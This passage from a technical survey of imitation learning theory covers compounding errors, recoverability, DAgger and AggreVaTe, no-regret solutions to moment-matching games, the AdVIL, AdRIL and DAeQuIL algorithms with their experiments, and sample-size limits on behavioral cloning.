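With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is about 28.7 mistakes, compared with one if every input were correct. One wrong output leads to another until a second error happens to cancel the first.

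### Recoverability

Some mistakes cost little because the expert could put them right at once. Swamy and colleagues call an expert and a moment class H-recoverable if

| f(s, a) − f(s, π_E) | < H for every state s, every action a and every f in the class of the expert's action values

In CLIFF, H must be about T, since a learner that falls at the first step loses T points even if the expert takes over. In LOOP, a contrasting example from the analysis by Ross and colleagues, the goal is to spend time in state s₁. A wrong action can lead to s₂, a state that never appears in the demonstrations, but an expert in s₂ would return to s₁ at once. If the learner loses one point for each step in s₂, a wrong action loses at most one point when the expert takes over, so H is 1.

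A learner can fail to recover from a mistake even when H is small. Suppose a clone starts in s₁, errs there 1 percent of the time, and always chooses wrongly in s₂ because it has no data about that state. Once in s₂, it never returns to s₁, and over 100 steps it loses 36.6 points on average. A learner that errs 1 percent of the time in both states is in s₂ with probability 0.01 at every step after the first, and loses only 0.99 points on average. Asking the expert what to do in s₂ would supply the missing data. A reward-matching learner could also detect the problem from its own runs, because it would spend far more time in s₂ than the expert does.

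A sufficient condition for recoverability is that taking any action and then following the expert for H − 1 steps leads to the same distribution of states as following the expert for all H steps. Rewards can then differ only during those H steps. If they differ by at most one per step, the total loss is at most H.

The constant H depends on both the expert and the moment class. Suppose a second expert in LOOP would stay in s₂ after reaching it. Starting from s₁, the two experts produce identical demonstrations, but H is 1 for the first and T − 1 for the second, so a learner with only recordings cannot tell how recoverable its task is. Now suppose the moment class in CLIFF has test functions that can penalize taking a₂ but not being in s_x. A fall then brings a penalty of one point under every function in the class, and H is 1. Adding a test function that penalizes being in s_x raises H to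 about T. Enlarging the moment class can never lower H, so a richer class can weaken this guarantee even when data are unlimited.

Foster and colleagues use a narrower constant, μ, the largest loss from a single deviation under the true reward alone. Unlike H, μ ignores deviations that improve on the expert. If the moment class contains the true reward, μ is at most H. Neither constant measures how good the expert is. In CLIFF, an expert who always drives straight over the edge has an H of about 1, because one better action only delays the fall by a step.

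### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An interactive expert and a reward-matching learner might both seem to avoid quadratic growth. Swamy and colleagues show the limits of this with an environment called UNICYCLE, in which the goal is to stay in s₁. Action a₁ stays there and action a₂ leads to s₂, where there is only one action and no way back. Each step in s₂ costs one point. If the learner takes a₂ with probability q whenever it is in s₁, its imitation gap is

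Σ_t q(1 − q)^(t−1) · (T − t)

where q(1 − q)^(t−1) is the probability of falling at step t and T − t is the number of steps that remain. (This is almost the road beside the ditch, except that the wrong action itself is free.) The table shows the gap for q = 0.01, alongside a learner in LOOP that errs 1 percent of the time in both states.

| Horizon T | LOOP | UNICYCLE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
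| 100 | 0.99 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 900 |

When the horizon T grows from 10 to 100, the loss in LOOP grows elevenfold and the loss in UNICYCLE more than eightyfold. Swamy and colleagues give a lower bound proportional to the error rate times T². This quadratic growth lasts only while qT is small, because the loss cannot exceed T. By T = 1,000, the learner almost always falls early, and its loss is close to T.

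An interactive expert cannot help the learner in s₂, because the only choice is in s₁, where the demonstrations already show the right action. More advice might make the learner's errors less frequent, but it cannot reduce the loss from each one.

Matching reward moments detects the problem. With a 1 percent error rate and T = 100, the payoff under the true reward is 36.6/200 = 0.183, and the reward bound correctly gives 36.6 points. The payoff is hard to reduce, because an accuracy of 0.01 requires an error rate of at most about 0.041 percent when T is 100, and about 0.0041 percent when T is 1,000. The bound of 2εT still holds, but keeping ε fixed as T grows requires the error rate to shrink in proportion to 1/T. In the on-policy game, a constant error rate q already keeps ε at or below q, but H is close to T, so the bound εHT is quadratic. For the gap to grow only in proportion to T, the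 error rate must again shrink in proportion to 1/T. If sensor noise, a policy network that is too small, or something else keeps the error rate above some minimum, neither kind of feedback prevents quadratic growth in an environment like this.

### What DAgger and AggreVaTe guarantee

An earlier version of the on-policy bound came from DAgger, the best-known method with an interactive expert. DAgger starts with a policy trained on the expert's trajectories. After each of the learner's runs, the expert labels the states the learner visited, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far.

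Ross and colleagues first prove a bound that holds for any policy, however it was trained. If ε is the policy's error rate at the states it visits itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance when the expert takes over afterward, then the imitation gap is at most uTε. The proof compares a series of drives in which the learner hands over to the expert one step later each time. Two neighboring drives differ only in who chooses one action, so their expected performance differs by at most u times the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at that step. Adding up the T differences gives the bound. This is the framework's on-policy bound, with u in place of H, for a learner whose accuracy equals its error rate.

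DAgger's own guarantee needs a strongly convex loss that is never smaller than the 0–1 error. After on the order of uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, at least one of its policies has an imitation gap of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight over the states visited in all the rounds. This version assumes unlimited trajectories in every round. With a fixed number per round, the required number of rounds grows in proportion to u²T².

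Ross and colleagues already noted that the benefit depends on u. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1. It also stays bounded if the expert returns within a few steps to the states it would normally have visited. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally serious, which can lead it to a bad policy. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a learner that drives straight off a cliff. After that, the expert is easy to imitate because it only goes straight. Suppose one policy goes over the edge at the first step, losing 100 points, and agrees with the expert on the other 99 steps. A second policy makes two minor steering errors that lose one point each. The first policy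 has the lower error rate, 1 percent compared with 2 percent, but it loses 98 more points.

Their algorithm AggreVaTe addresses this by recording costs. The learner drives until a random time and tries an action, then the expert finishes the drive. The total cost from that action on becomes a training example, and the learner looks for a policy that chooses actions with a low expected cost. As the number of rounds grows, the imitation gap is at most T · ε_class, where ε_class is the average extra cost per decision of the best policy in the learner's class, compared with the best available action. The average is over the states visited in training, and each cost assumes that the expert completes the drive.

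AggreVaTe's bound omits the constant u because ε_class already measures errors in units of cost. In CLIFF, with T = 100 and a 10 percent chance of falling at the first step, DAgger's error rate is 0.001 and u is 100, so uTε is 10. The average excess cost is 0.1 per decision, so AggreVaTe's bound is also 10. The same difference in scale makes ε incomparable across the matching games.

Ross and Bagnell also include a term for the early rounds. It is proportional to the expert's largest possible remaining cost, Q_max, and vanishes as the number of rounds grows. Swamy and colleagues equate Q_max with H, but the two can differ. For example, if every step had an unavoidable cost of one, Q_max would equal T, but no mistake would be harder to undo.

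Estimating the costs adds another source of error. If the learner tries actions uniformly at random and fits the costs by regression, the limiting bound becomes 2√K · T · √ε_reg, where K is the number of actions and ε_reg is the excess squared error of the best available regressor. Because of the square root, reducing ε_reg a hundredfold tightens the bound only tenfold.

Like H, the costs in AggreVaTe are calculated as if the expert takes over after the mistake, but the learner has to keep driving. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs, while a longer road carries no risk. The narrow road has a low cost for the expert, so the learner heads for it. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on that road, the learner eventually falls, even though it could have driven the longer one safely. The bound still holds, but ε_class is large, so the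 guarantee is of little use.

### When the demonstrations already show how to recover

An expert who labels states on demand is often unavailable, especially when the labels are fast steering commands. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) ask when a learner can avoid compounding errors without such an expert. They call the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's covariate shift. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to predict braking from its previous action. The prediction is nearly always right on the recordings, but once the car brakes by mistake, that action leads it to predict braking again at the next step, so it keeps braking.

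They distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations. In the easy regime, the learner's class contains the expert's policy. Cloning can then reduce its error rate to zero, which remains zero when multiplied by T².

In the regime they call Goldilocks, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, but it visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Its error rate on its own states is then at most C times its error rate ε on the recordings. Combining this with the earlier bound gives

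J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ min(TCuε, T²ε)

for costs between 0 and 1. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 5 points instead of 100. In LOOP, a perfect expert never visits s₂, so C is infinite for any learner that does. An expert who slips into s₂ on 1 percent of steps and comes back makes C finite, and also records the way back. A few mistakes in the demonstrations can therefore help the learner.

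In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and reaches states the expert never visits. Spencer and colleagues consider an interactive expert necessary here. UNICYCLE adds that the mistakes must also be recoverable. Spencer and colleagues likewise note that large losses remain possible when one action leads irreversibly from a good path to a bad one.

ALICE, a family of algorithms for the Goldilocks regime, needs recordings and a simulator but no further help from the expert. One version runs the learner in the simulator, estimates how much more often it visits each state than the expert does, and weights the recorded states accordingly. If the weighted error rate is ε and the weights are off by γ on average, the bound is Tu(ε + γ), which no longer includes the factor of C.

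A second version matches moments of the next state, as in the FAIL algorithm of Sun, Vemula and colleagues. The earlier bound for FAIL was quadratic in T. Spencer and colleagues obtain a bound of 2T(ε + ε_be) under one-step recoverability, where ε_be is again the inherent Bellman error. One-step recoverability means that from any distribution of states, some policy can bring the next-state moments back to within ε of the expert's in a single step. They admit that this is often a very strong requirement. A car that has drifted half a lane may need several steps to get back, even if the drift does very little harm.

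Standard benchmarks show little sign of the quadratic growth. Spencer and colleagues trained plain cloning on 25 expert trajectories per task. It scored 5,349 on the walker, compared with the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on the half-cheetah, compared with the expert's 4,487. It did worse on the ant, with 3,353 compared with 4,186, although the scores there varied widely between runs. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had failed, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different model classes. They conclude that these tasks belong to the easy regime.

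Swamy and colleagues also found that cloning, given 25 trajectories, nearly matched the expert on two simulated robots, but their reward-matching method needed far fewer trajectories on the half-cheetah. So reward matching's advantage there seems to come from using scarce data better, and it is weak evidence about compounding errors. A direct test would need tasks in which the learner cannot quite represent the expert's policy but the demonstrations still cover the states the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues call for such benchmarks, with a shared set of demonstrations and a score that counts disagreements with the expert on the learner's own trajectories.

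## Solving the matching games: no-regret learning and three algorithms

The bounds on the imitation gap hold for any policy that solves its matching game to accuracy ε, but they don't provide a way to find one. For that, Swamy and colleagues borrow a method from the theory of repeated games, in which one player changes its choice slightly each round and the other always plays its best reply. The method has two versions, depending on which player moves slowly, and they derive three practical algorithms from it: AdVIL, AdRIL and DAeQuIL.

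### Why one player has to move slowly

Suppose an episode has a single step, in which the expert goes left 70 percent of the time and right otherwise. The learner goes left with probability p. Each test function has the value w/2 for left and −w/2 for right, with w between −1 and 1, so the payoff is

U(p, w) = w · (p − 0.7)

The learner minimizes the payoff and the opponent maximizes it. When p = 0.7, the payoff is zero for every w, so p = 0.7 is the learner's equilibrium choice.

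A best response is the choice that does best against the other player's current choice. If both players play best responses in this game, their choices never settle. When the learner goes left too often, the opponent picks w = 1, and the learner responds by always going right. The opponent then picks w = −1, and the learner switches to always going left. Over many rounds the learner goes left half the time, so even its average behavior is wrong.

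A no-regret algorithm is more cautious. In each of M rounds it makes a choice x_i, and only afterwards receives the loss function ℓ_i for that round. Its regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best single choice in hindsight:

Regret(M) = Σ ℓ_i(x_i) − min over x of Σ ℓ_i(x)

The algorithm has no regret if Regret(M)/M goes to zero for every sequence of losses, including one that an adversary picks. Gradient descent with small steps achieves this for convex losses, and its average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Another example is follow the regularized leader, which makes the choice that minimizes the total loss over past rounds plus a penalty that discourages large changes between rounds.

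### The primal scheme

In the primal scheme, the policy follows a no-regret algorithm and the test function is a best response to it. Let π_i be the policy in round i and f_i the test function with the highest payoff against it. The loss function for round i is U(π, f_i). If the average regret after M rounds is at most δ, then

(1/M) Σ U(π_i, f_i) ≤ min over π in Π of (1/M) Σ U(π, f_i) + δ

If Π contains the expert's policy, the minimum is at most zero, because the expert's policy has a payoff of zero against every test function. The average payoff on the left is therefore at most δ, so the payoff in at least one round is also at most δ. The test function in that round was the best response to the policy, so no test function gives a payoff above δ against it. The learner keeps that policy.

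This proof doesn't require a finite number of states. If the opponent's replies fall short of the best payoff by up to η, the guarantee weakens only to δ + η. If Π doesn't contain the expert's policy, the payoff is within δ of the lowest worst-case payoff that any policy in Π can reach. In the left-right game, a learner that changes p by 0.01 per round moves steadily toward 0.7 and then stays within 0.01 of it.

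The hard part is finding a no-regret algorithm for policies. With off-policy value moments, the learner can compute the loss for any candidate policy because it is an average over recorded states. The loss for reward moments depends on the states the candidate would reach, so the learner must explore to discover them. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) handles unknown dynamics with optimistic policy updates, which rate actions more favorably when their consequences are still uncertain. Both players learn gradually, and the proof bounds the method's total regret with one term for each player's regret and one for the sampling error in the demonstrations.

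### The dual scheme and the need for entropy

The dual scheme reverses the roles. A no-regret algorithm updates the test function, and the policy is a best response to it. The scheme suits reward moments because finding a best response to a fixed test function is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

However, the policies it produces may not converge. In the left-right game, the best response is "always left" when w is negative and "always right" when w is positive. If the opponent changes w by a small step η times (p − 0.7), then w rises by 0.3η after each round of "always left" and falls by 0.7η after each round of "always right". So w stays near zero, and the learner plays "always left" in about 70 percent of the rounds and "always right" in the rest. The average over rounds is correct, but neither policy is correct on its own, since the opponent can get a payoff of 0.3 against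 "always left" and 0.7 against "always right".

The problem remains even if the learner knows the opponent's equilibrium choice. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) give a general reason in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. Every fixed reward function has a deterministic policy that maximizes it, but the solution to a matching problem may have to be random. When it does, no fixed reward can make it the only optimal policy, as in the 70/30 example from the derivation of GAIL.

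One remedy is to keep all the policies and average their occupancy measures. Zahavy and colleagues show that the gap between this average and the optimum is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets, so it is small when both regrets are low. A program can act on the average by choosing one of the stored policies at random before each episode. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning worked roughly like this. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) shows that a slight modification of their algorithm is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, which minimizes a convex function by repeatedly moving an average toward the best response. The same paper adds steps that reduce the weight on bad policies from earlier rounds. But storing many policies is inconvenient when each is a large neural network.

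Swamy and colleagues instead add an entropy bonus, so that the learner minimizes U(π, f) − α · H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the policy and α sets the size of the bonus. In the left-right game, the best response becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(w/α))

This varies smoothly with w and equals 0.7 when w = −0.85α. Each w now has exactly one best response, and the equilibrium is a single random policy. A small α makes that policy sensitive to errors in w. If w is 0.01 too high, p drops from 0.70 to 0.68 when α is 0.1, but to 0.46 when α is 0.01.

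Their entropy lemma describes the trade-off. Suppose the learner solves the game with the bonus to accuracy δ′. No test function in the original game can then give a payoff above

Q_M · √(2δ′/α) + αT · (ln|A| + ln|S|)

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, and Q_M is the difference between the largest and smallest action values. The second term is the distortion from the bonus, which shrinks with α. The first term covers errors in solving the game, and it grows as α shrinks. The final policy in the dual scheme is the best response to the average test function over all rounds, which doubles the first term.

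### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of Swamy and colleagues covers both schemes and all three kinds of moments. It guarantees that, after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/δ, T, ln|S| and ln|A|, each scheme finds a policy against which no test function gives a payoff above δ. Substituting δ for ε in the earlier bounds then limits the imitation gap, for example to 2δT for reward moments.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and a complete policy class, which contains every possible policy, including those that depend on the whole history. These assumptions are needed because the payoff must be linear in the learner's choice and, as in the derivation of GAIL, it is usually not linear in the action probabilities at each step. Swamy and colleagues therefore represent a policy by the product of its action probabilities along each possible history, which makes the payoff linear.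 The payoff is not linear in the weights of a neural network, so the theorem doesn't cover the policies that the practical algorithms train.

The theorem also assumes that each player has an oracle, a subroutine that supplies the no-regret choices or the best responses. Its measure of running time is the number of rounds, which leaves out the computation within each round. In the dual scheme for reward moments, each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, which can require a search that grows exponentially with the horizon.

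The polynomial for the dual scheme is also very large. To reach accuracy δ, Swamy and colleagues set

α = δ / (2T · (ln|A| + ln|S|)) and δ′ = δ²α / (32 · Q_M²)

With T = 100, 1,000 states, 4 actions, Q_M = 1 and δ = 0.01, α is about 0.000006 and δ′ is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If average regret falls as 1/√M, reaching δ′ takes on the order of 10²¹ rounds, compared with 10,000 for the primal scheme, ignoring constants. Halving δ multiplies the rounds by 4 in the primal scheme and by 64 in the dual. These are worst-case figures, and practical dual methods work with far fewer rounds and a much larger bonus. Swamy and colleagues hope that the expression for α offers rough guidance on setting it, but judging by these figures, the value it gives would be far too cautious.

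### Earlier methods, by moment and by scheme

Swamy and colleagues use the two schemes to sort earlier imitation methods along with their own.

| Moments matched | Primal | Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy value | ValueDICE, AdVIL | (none) |
| Reward | GAIL | Abbeel and Ng, maximum margin planning, LEARCH, maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, SQIL, AdRIL |
| On-policy value | DAgger, guided policy search, interactive FAIL, DAeQuIL | (none) |

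Maximum margin planning and LEARCH learn a cost function under which the expert's plan beats the alternatives. Maximum-entropy inverse optimal control is an early form of inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy term. Guided policy search trains a policy to follow trajectories from a separate optimizer. Interactive FAIL is the version of FAIL in which the expert takes over for one step.

The division between the columns isn't always sharp. GAIL takes one step for the classifier and one for the policy in each round, so neither player computes a full best response. Zahavy and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying each player's method separately. They say GAIL's policy player uses reinforcement learning and its cost player follows the leader, meaning it picks the best cost function against the average of the past policies. Abbeel and Ng's cost player also follows the leader, but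 their policy player computes a full best response.

Swamy and colleagues remark that there has been little work on dual methods for value moments. For off-policy moments, a short calculation suggests that the missing method is a familiar one. Add an entropy bonus at each recorded state s and let the learner respond to a fixed test function f. The best response is

π_f(a|s) ∝ exp(−f(s, a)/α)

and the learner's minimum is −α · log Σ_a exp(−f(s, a)/α). Subtracting f(s, a_t) for the recorded action a_t, as U₂ does, leaves α · log π_f(a_t|s). The opponent, which chooses f to maximize the payoff, therefore maximizes the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. This is behavioral cloning with a logarithmic loss, where −f/α plays the role of the policy network's raw outputs.

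IQ-Learn, an offline method that learns an action-value function Q and uses its softmax as the policy, has the same structure. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that maximizing the main part of its objective minimizes a KL divergence between that softmax and the expert's policy. According to the note, adding any function of the state alone to Q does not change this part of the objective. The same holds for f in U₂, so the learned f need not resemble a true value function. Viano and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Xu, Wang and others that objectives like IQ-Learn's can reduce to cloning and still suffer from compounding errors.

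Viano and colleagues have since described an algorithm that fits the other empty cell, although they don't present it that way. Q-OVI, a variant of their on-policy method OVI, keeps a weight on each member of a finite set of candidate value functions. After each expert label, it raises the weights of the candidates that assign a higher value to the expert's action than to the learner's. The policy then takes the action with the highest weighted-average value. Q-OVI needs no entropy bonus because it averages the policies. Like OVI, it trains one time step at a time, so averaging action probabilities gives the same result as mixing whole policies. The number of expert labels grows only as 1/ε² for an imitation gap of ε, but the algorithm has to list the candidate functions, which is impractical for neural networks.

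### AdVIL: gradient steps on recorded data

AdVIL (Adversarial Value-moment Imitation Learning) matches off-policy value moments, so it needs only recordings. Each iteration takes a batch of 1,024 recorded state-action pairs, and the policy proposes an action in each state. The program then computes

L(π, f) = average of f(s, π) − f(s, a)

over the batch. It moves the weights of the test-function network in the direction that raises L, and then moves the weights of the policy network in the direction that lowers it. Training stops when L falls below a threshold.

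AdVIL counts as a primal method because its test function learns much faster than its policy, with a learning rate of 0.0008 compared with 0.000008. The test function can therefore get close to a best response before the policy changes much. Otherwise the stopping rule would be unreliable, because a poor test function also makes L low.

Even in the left-right game, gradient steps can fail to converge. If w is unbounded and the players take turns, p oscillates around 0.7 indefinitely, however small the steps are. Penalizing large values of w makes the oscillations shrink. AdVIL similarly limits its test function with a gradient penalty, a technique from work on Wasserstein generative adversarial networks. It also regularizes the policy network, in part with a mean-squared-error term. Swamy and colleagues found that small learning rates, large batches and regularization of both players were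 critical for stable convergence.

### AdRIL: a kernel test function and its relation to SQIL

AdRIL (Adversarial Reward-moment Imitation Learning) matches reward moments over a kernel class. For such a class, the gradient of the payoff with respect to f is the kernel witness function, so the opponent doesn't need a neural network. AdRIL repeats three steps:

1. The learner runs its policy and adds the state-action pairs it visits to a store that holds all its earlier runs.
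2. The algorithm sets the cost of each pair to its average similarity to the stored learner pairs minus its average similarity to the expert's pairs.
3. The learner trains on this cost with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has an entropy bonus and reuses stored experience.

After k rounds, the newest runs make up only 1/k of the store, so the cost function changes more and more slowly. This makes AdRIL a dual method. Kim and Park's kernel method would count as primal, because it recomputes the witness from the latest runs alone and then takes only one policy step.

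The simplest kernel is an indicator, which equals 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise. Suppose the expert's recordings contain 100 pairs, the learner visits 100 new pairs in each of 10 rounds, and no pair repeats. After rescaling, each of the expert's pairs has a reward of 1 and each of the learner's has a reward of −0.1. These rewards sum to zero, since 100 × 1 = 1,000 × 0.1. In continuous spaces, a Gaussian kernel spreads the rewards to nearby pairs.

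A standard gradient method would add up the witnesses from all the rounds instead of averaging them. Swamy and colleagues point out that dividing by the number of rounds rescales the cost without changing which policy is optimal, but the scale does matter when there is an entropy bonus. In the left-right game with an indicator kernel, averaging leads to a policy that goes left about 67 percent of the time when α is 0.1 and 60 percent when α is 0.5. Adding up the witnesses would give 70 percent in both cases, provided the steps were small enough.

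SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) predates AdRIL and is even simpler. It gives every demonstrated pair a reward of 1 and every pair from the learner's own runs a reward of 0, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. *SQIL* (2019) interprets the method as behavioral cloning with a regularizer that encourages long-horizon imitation. The method did better than cloning and about as well as GAIL on a range of control tasks and Atari games.

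Swamy and colleagues describe SQIL as a degenerate case of AdRIL that never updates its test function, so it has no guarantee on solution quality and needs early stopping. Each sample keeps its reward label, but the average reward for a state-action pair can still change. When half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations, that average is p_E/(p_E + p_L), where p_E is the pair's share of the expert's data and p_L its share of the learner's stored data. This is the probability that the pair came from the expert, which GAIL's classifier estimates. As the learner repeats a demonstrated action, the average reward for that action falls from 1 toward ½. This may explain why constant rewards work as well as they do, but in continuous spaces pairs rarely repeat, so the effect depends on how the value network generalizes.

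### DAeQuIL: DAgger with adversarial losses

DAeQuIL (DAgger-esque Qu-moment Imitation Learning) matches on-policy value moments and needs an interactive expert. It starts from a cloned policy and then repeats the following steps:

1. The learner runs its policy, and the expert states what it would have done in each state.
2. The opponent finds the test function f_i with the largest average difference between the learner's actions and the expert's in those states, and stores it with them.
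3. The learner fits a new policy to all the rounds so far, using each round's test function on that round's states. A cloning loss and a regularizer are added to the total.

The last step is follow-the-regularized-leader, so DAeQuIL is a primal method. DAgger has the same loop but penalizes disagreement with the expert the same way in every round, whereas DAeQuIL's penalty depends on which differences stand out in the learner's latest runs.

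This procedure doesn't quite solve the on-policy game. If d_i is the distribution of states in round i, the loss for that round is

ℓ_i(π) = E over s from d_i of [ f_i(s, π) − f_i(s, π_E) ]

An exact solution would take the states from π itself, but π changes with every gradient step, so the learner would have to collect new runs after each step. DAeQuIL instead evaluates candidate policies on states that earlier policies reached.

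The guarantee still holds if Π contains the expert's policy, for the same reason as in the primal proof. The expert's policy has zero loss in every round, regardless of which policy generated the states, so the average of ℓ_i(π_i) is at most δ. Each ℓ_i(π_i) is the largest payoff of any test function against π_i, because the states in round i come from π_i.

When Π doesn't contain the expert's policy, the shortcut needs a stronger assumption. Some policy in Π must closely match the expert's moments on all the states that policies in Π could reach. An exact solution would only require a close match on the states that the policy itself reaches. Suppose a policy in Π can imitate the expert on the main road but not on dirt tracks, and it never leaves the main road. It satisfies the weaker condition, but fails the stronger one if other policies in Π drive onto the tracks.

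### The 2021 experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested AdVIL and AdRIL on two robots, the half-cheetah and the ant, in the PyBullet physics simulator, running each algorithm five times. The offline methods learned from 5 to 25 expert trajectories. The reward-matching methods had 5 trajectories on the half-cheetah and 20 on the ant, plus 500,000 steps in the simulator. With 25 trajectories, plain cloning was already close to the expert.

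| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning as a share of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,154 | 2,083 | 97% |
| Ant | 2,585 | 2,526 | 98% |

AdVIL performed about as well as cloning and ValueDICE in most of the tests. On these tasks, an offline method can improve little on cloning when data are plentiful, and Li and colleagues later gave theoretical reasons to expect ValueDICE and cloning to behave alike offline. The results show that a linear objective can replace ValueDICE's exponential one without hurting performance, but not that weighting errors by value improves on cloning.

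AdVIL's clearest advantage was speed. It needed 50,000 training steps on the half-cheetah and 100,000 on the ant, compared with 500,000 for ValueDICE. However, 500,000 was the default in the ValueDICE code, so the comparison may overstate how many steps ValueDICE needed. Swamy and colleagues also had to change that code, because the version Kostrikov and colleagues released used samples from the learner's own runs even with the relevant option switched off.

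AdVIL's performance could collapse if training continued beyond the recommended number of steps. Swamy and colleagues say that a user can catch this without running the policy, because the policy's loss starts to fluctuate sharply after a long steady decline. The guarantee for the primal scheme does not rule out such a collapse, because it applies only to the best policy over all the rounds, and only if the no-regret condition holds.

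AdRIL did better than GAIL on both robots and avoided SQIL's sudden drops in performance. The comparison with SQIL is more informative because both methods used soft actor-critic with similar settings. Soft actor-critic reuses old experience, whereas GAIL normally discards it after each update, so AdRIL's lead over GAIL may be due as much to the policy optimizer as to the kernel test function. GAIL also ran for only 500,000 simulator steps, a fiftieth of what Ho and Ermon used on most of their larger tasks. A comparison with DAC, an adversarial method that also reuses old experience, would have helped separate these explanations.

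AdRIL was sensitive to how often it updated its test function. Swamy and colleagues tried six intervals between 1,250 and 50,000 steps and chose the shortest, which gave the most stable updates. On the ant task, they also drew half of the training samples from the expert's trajectories, as SQIL does. This sometimes made training more stable, but on other tasks it significantly slowed learning.

DAeQuIL was tested separately on two simpler problems. One was a rocket-landing task in which the position of the lander's legs was hidden from the policy to make imitation harder. DAeQuIL and DAgger both quickly reached the expert's level, so adversarial losses made no difference on this task.

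The other problem was the drone flight through a forest described earlier, in which DAgger flew into trees because it averaged the expert's left and right turns. DAeQuIL received two handpicked moments: a warning signal for an imminent crash, and the size of the proposed change in heading, regardless of direction. The expert turned sharply whenever the warning was on, so the learner had to turn sharply too, but it could choose either side. DAeQuIL got much farther through the forest than DAgger.

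This result shows the value of a well-chosen moment class more than the value of the DAeQuIL loop. The designer knew that the direction of a turn didn't matter and built that knowledge into the moments. DAgger used a squared-error loss without that knowledge. DAgger might also have avoided the trees with a policy that can represent two separate choices. All the runs used the same forest layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned behavior carries over to a new one.

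Later comparisons give only indirect evidence about the three algorithms. Sun and colleagues report that SoftDICE, their offline method, consistently beats ValueDICE on standard control tasks, so matching ValueDICE is no longer a strong result for an offline method. In 2026, Viano and colleagues named DAeQuIL and its on-policy template as the closest predecessor of OVI, but they compared OVI only with cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, not with DAeQuIL.

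## What a limited number of demonstrations does to moment matching

The bounds in ε apply to a learner that knows the expert's true averages. A real learner has only N recorded trajectories, whose averages differ from the true ones by chance. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two sources of loss. Optimization error comes from solving the matching game imperfectly, and more training reduces it. Statistical error comes from chance in the recordings and remains however long the learner trains.

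Suppose the learner solves the game against the recordings D exactly. If it can represent the expert's policy, it can get at least as close to D as the expert is. When the moment class F contains the true reward, the earlier bound from the triangle inequality then becomes

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2 · d_F(π_E, D)

The sampling error counts twice because the expert and the learner may lie on opposite sides of the recordings. (Rewards in this section lie between 0 and 1 per step, except where a bound on the total reward replaces this.)

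### A wrong action that improves the match

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues give a two-state example in which matching the recordings makes the learner take an action that the expert never takes. The states can be pictured as a drone being over open ground or among trees. The drone starts among trees on 1/√N of flights. The expert's first action sends it to either place with equal probability. If the drone starts among trees, the only other action is to stay there. After the first step the drone cannot change places, and it earns one point for each later step over open ground.

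With T = 100 and N = 100, the drone starts among trees on 10 percent of flights. Suppose 10 of the recordings start there, as expected, but 55 end up among trees instead of the expected 50. A learner that copies the expert ends up among trees on 50 percent of flights, 5 percentage points below the recorded share on each of the last 99 steps. A learner that stays put whenever it starts among trees ends up there on 0.9 × 50 + 10 = 55 percent of flights. It matches the recordings exactly on the last 99 steps but takes a wrong first action on 10 percent of flights. The total variation distance from the recordings, summed over the steps, is 4.95 for the learner that copies the expert and 0.10 for the learner that stays put.

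By matching the recordings more closely, the learner loses 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 points of true reward. Cloning would have lost nothing, because all ten recordings that start among trees show the correct action. An imbalance at least this large occurs in about 18 percent of data sets of 100 flights. The loss doesn't depend on how often the drone starts among trees, because if it started there more often, the learner would take the wrong action on just enough flights to reproduce the imbalance. The typical imbalance shrinks as 1/√N, and the learner loses reward because of it on nearly every step. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues use this construction to prove that, for T ≥ 4, empirical moment matching can lose on the order of T/√N points with a probability that does not vanish as N grows.

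### Rates when a table can list the states

The example shows that the loss can be this large. It cannot be much larger when the number of states |S| is finite and the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. To see this, let the moment class contain all functions with values between −1 and 1, chosen separately for each step. If the expert is in state s at step t with probability p_s, the fraction of the N demonstrations in s at that step differs from p_s by at most √(p_s/N) in expectation. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, these errors sum to at most √(|S|/N) over all states, and the total variation distance is half their sum. Counting the sampling error twice and adding over T steps gives an expected imitation gap of at most T√(|S|/N).

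Cloning, by contrast, can go wrong only in states that the recordings miss, because it copies the expert correctly in every recorded state. The probability that the expert's state at a given step is missing from N recordings is at most |S|/(eN), where e ≈ 2.72. A wrong action in such a state can lose all the remaining reward, so summing over steps gives a gap on the order of |S|T²/N.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves this rate for cloning up to a factor of log N, and shows that no method that works only from recordings can do better in the worst case. In the paper's worst-case environment, each good state has one action that earns a point and leads to another good state, while every other action ends reward for the rest of the episode. A learner in an unrecorded state can only guess which action is the good one. With a simulator,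 it could find out which action leads back to recorded states.

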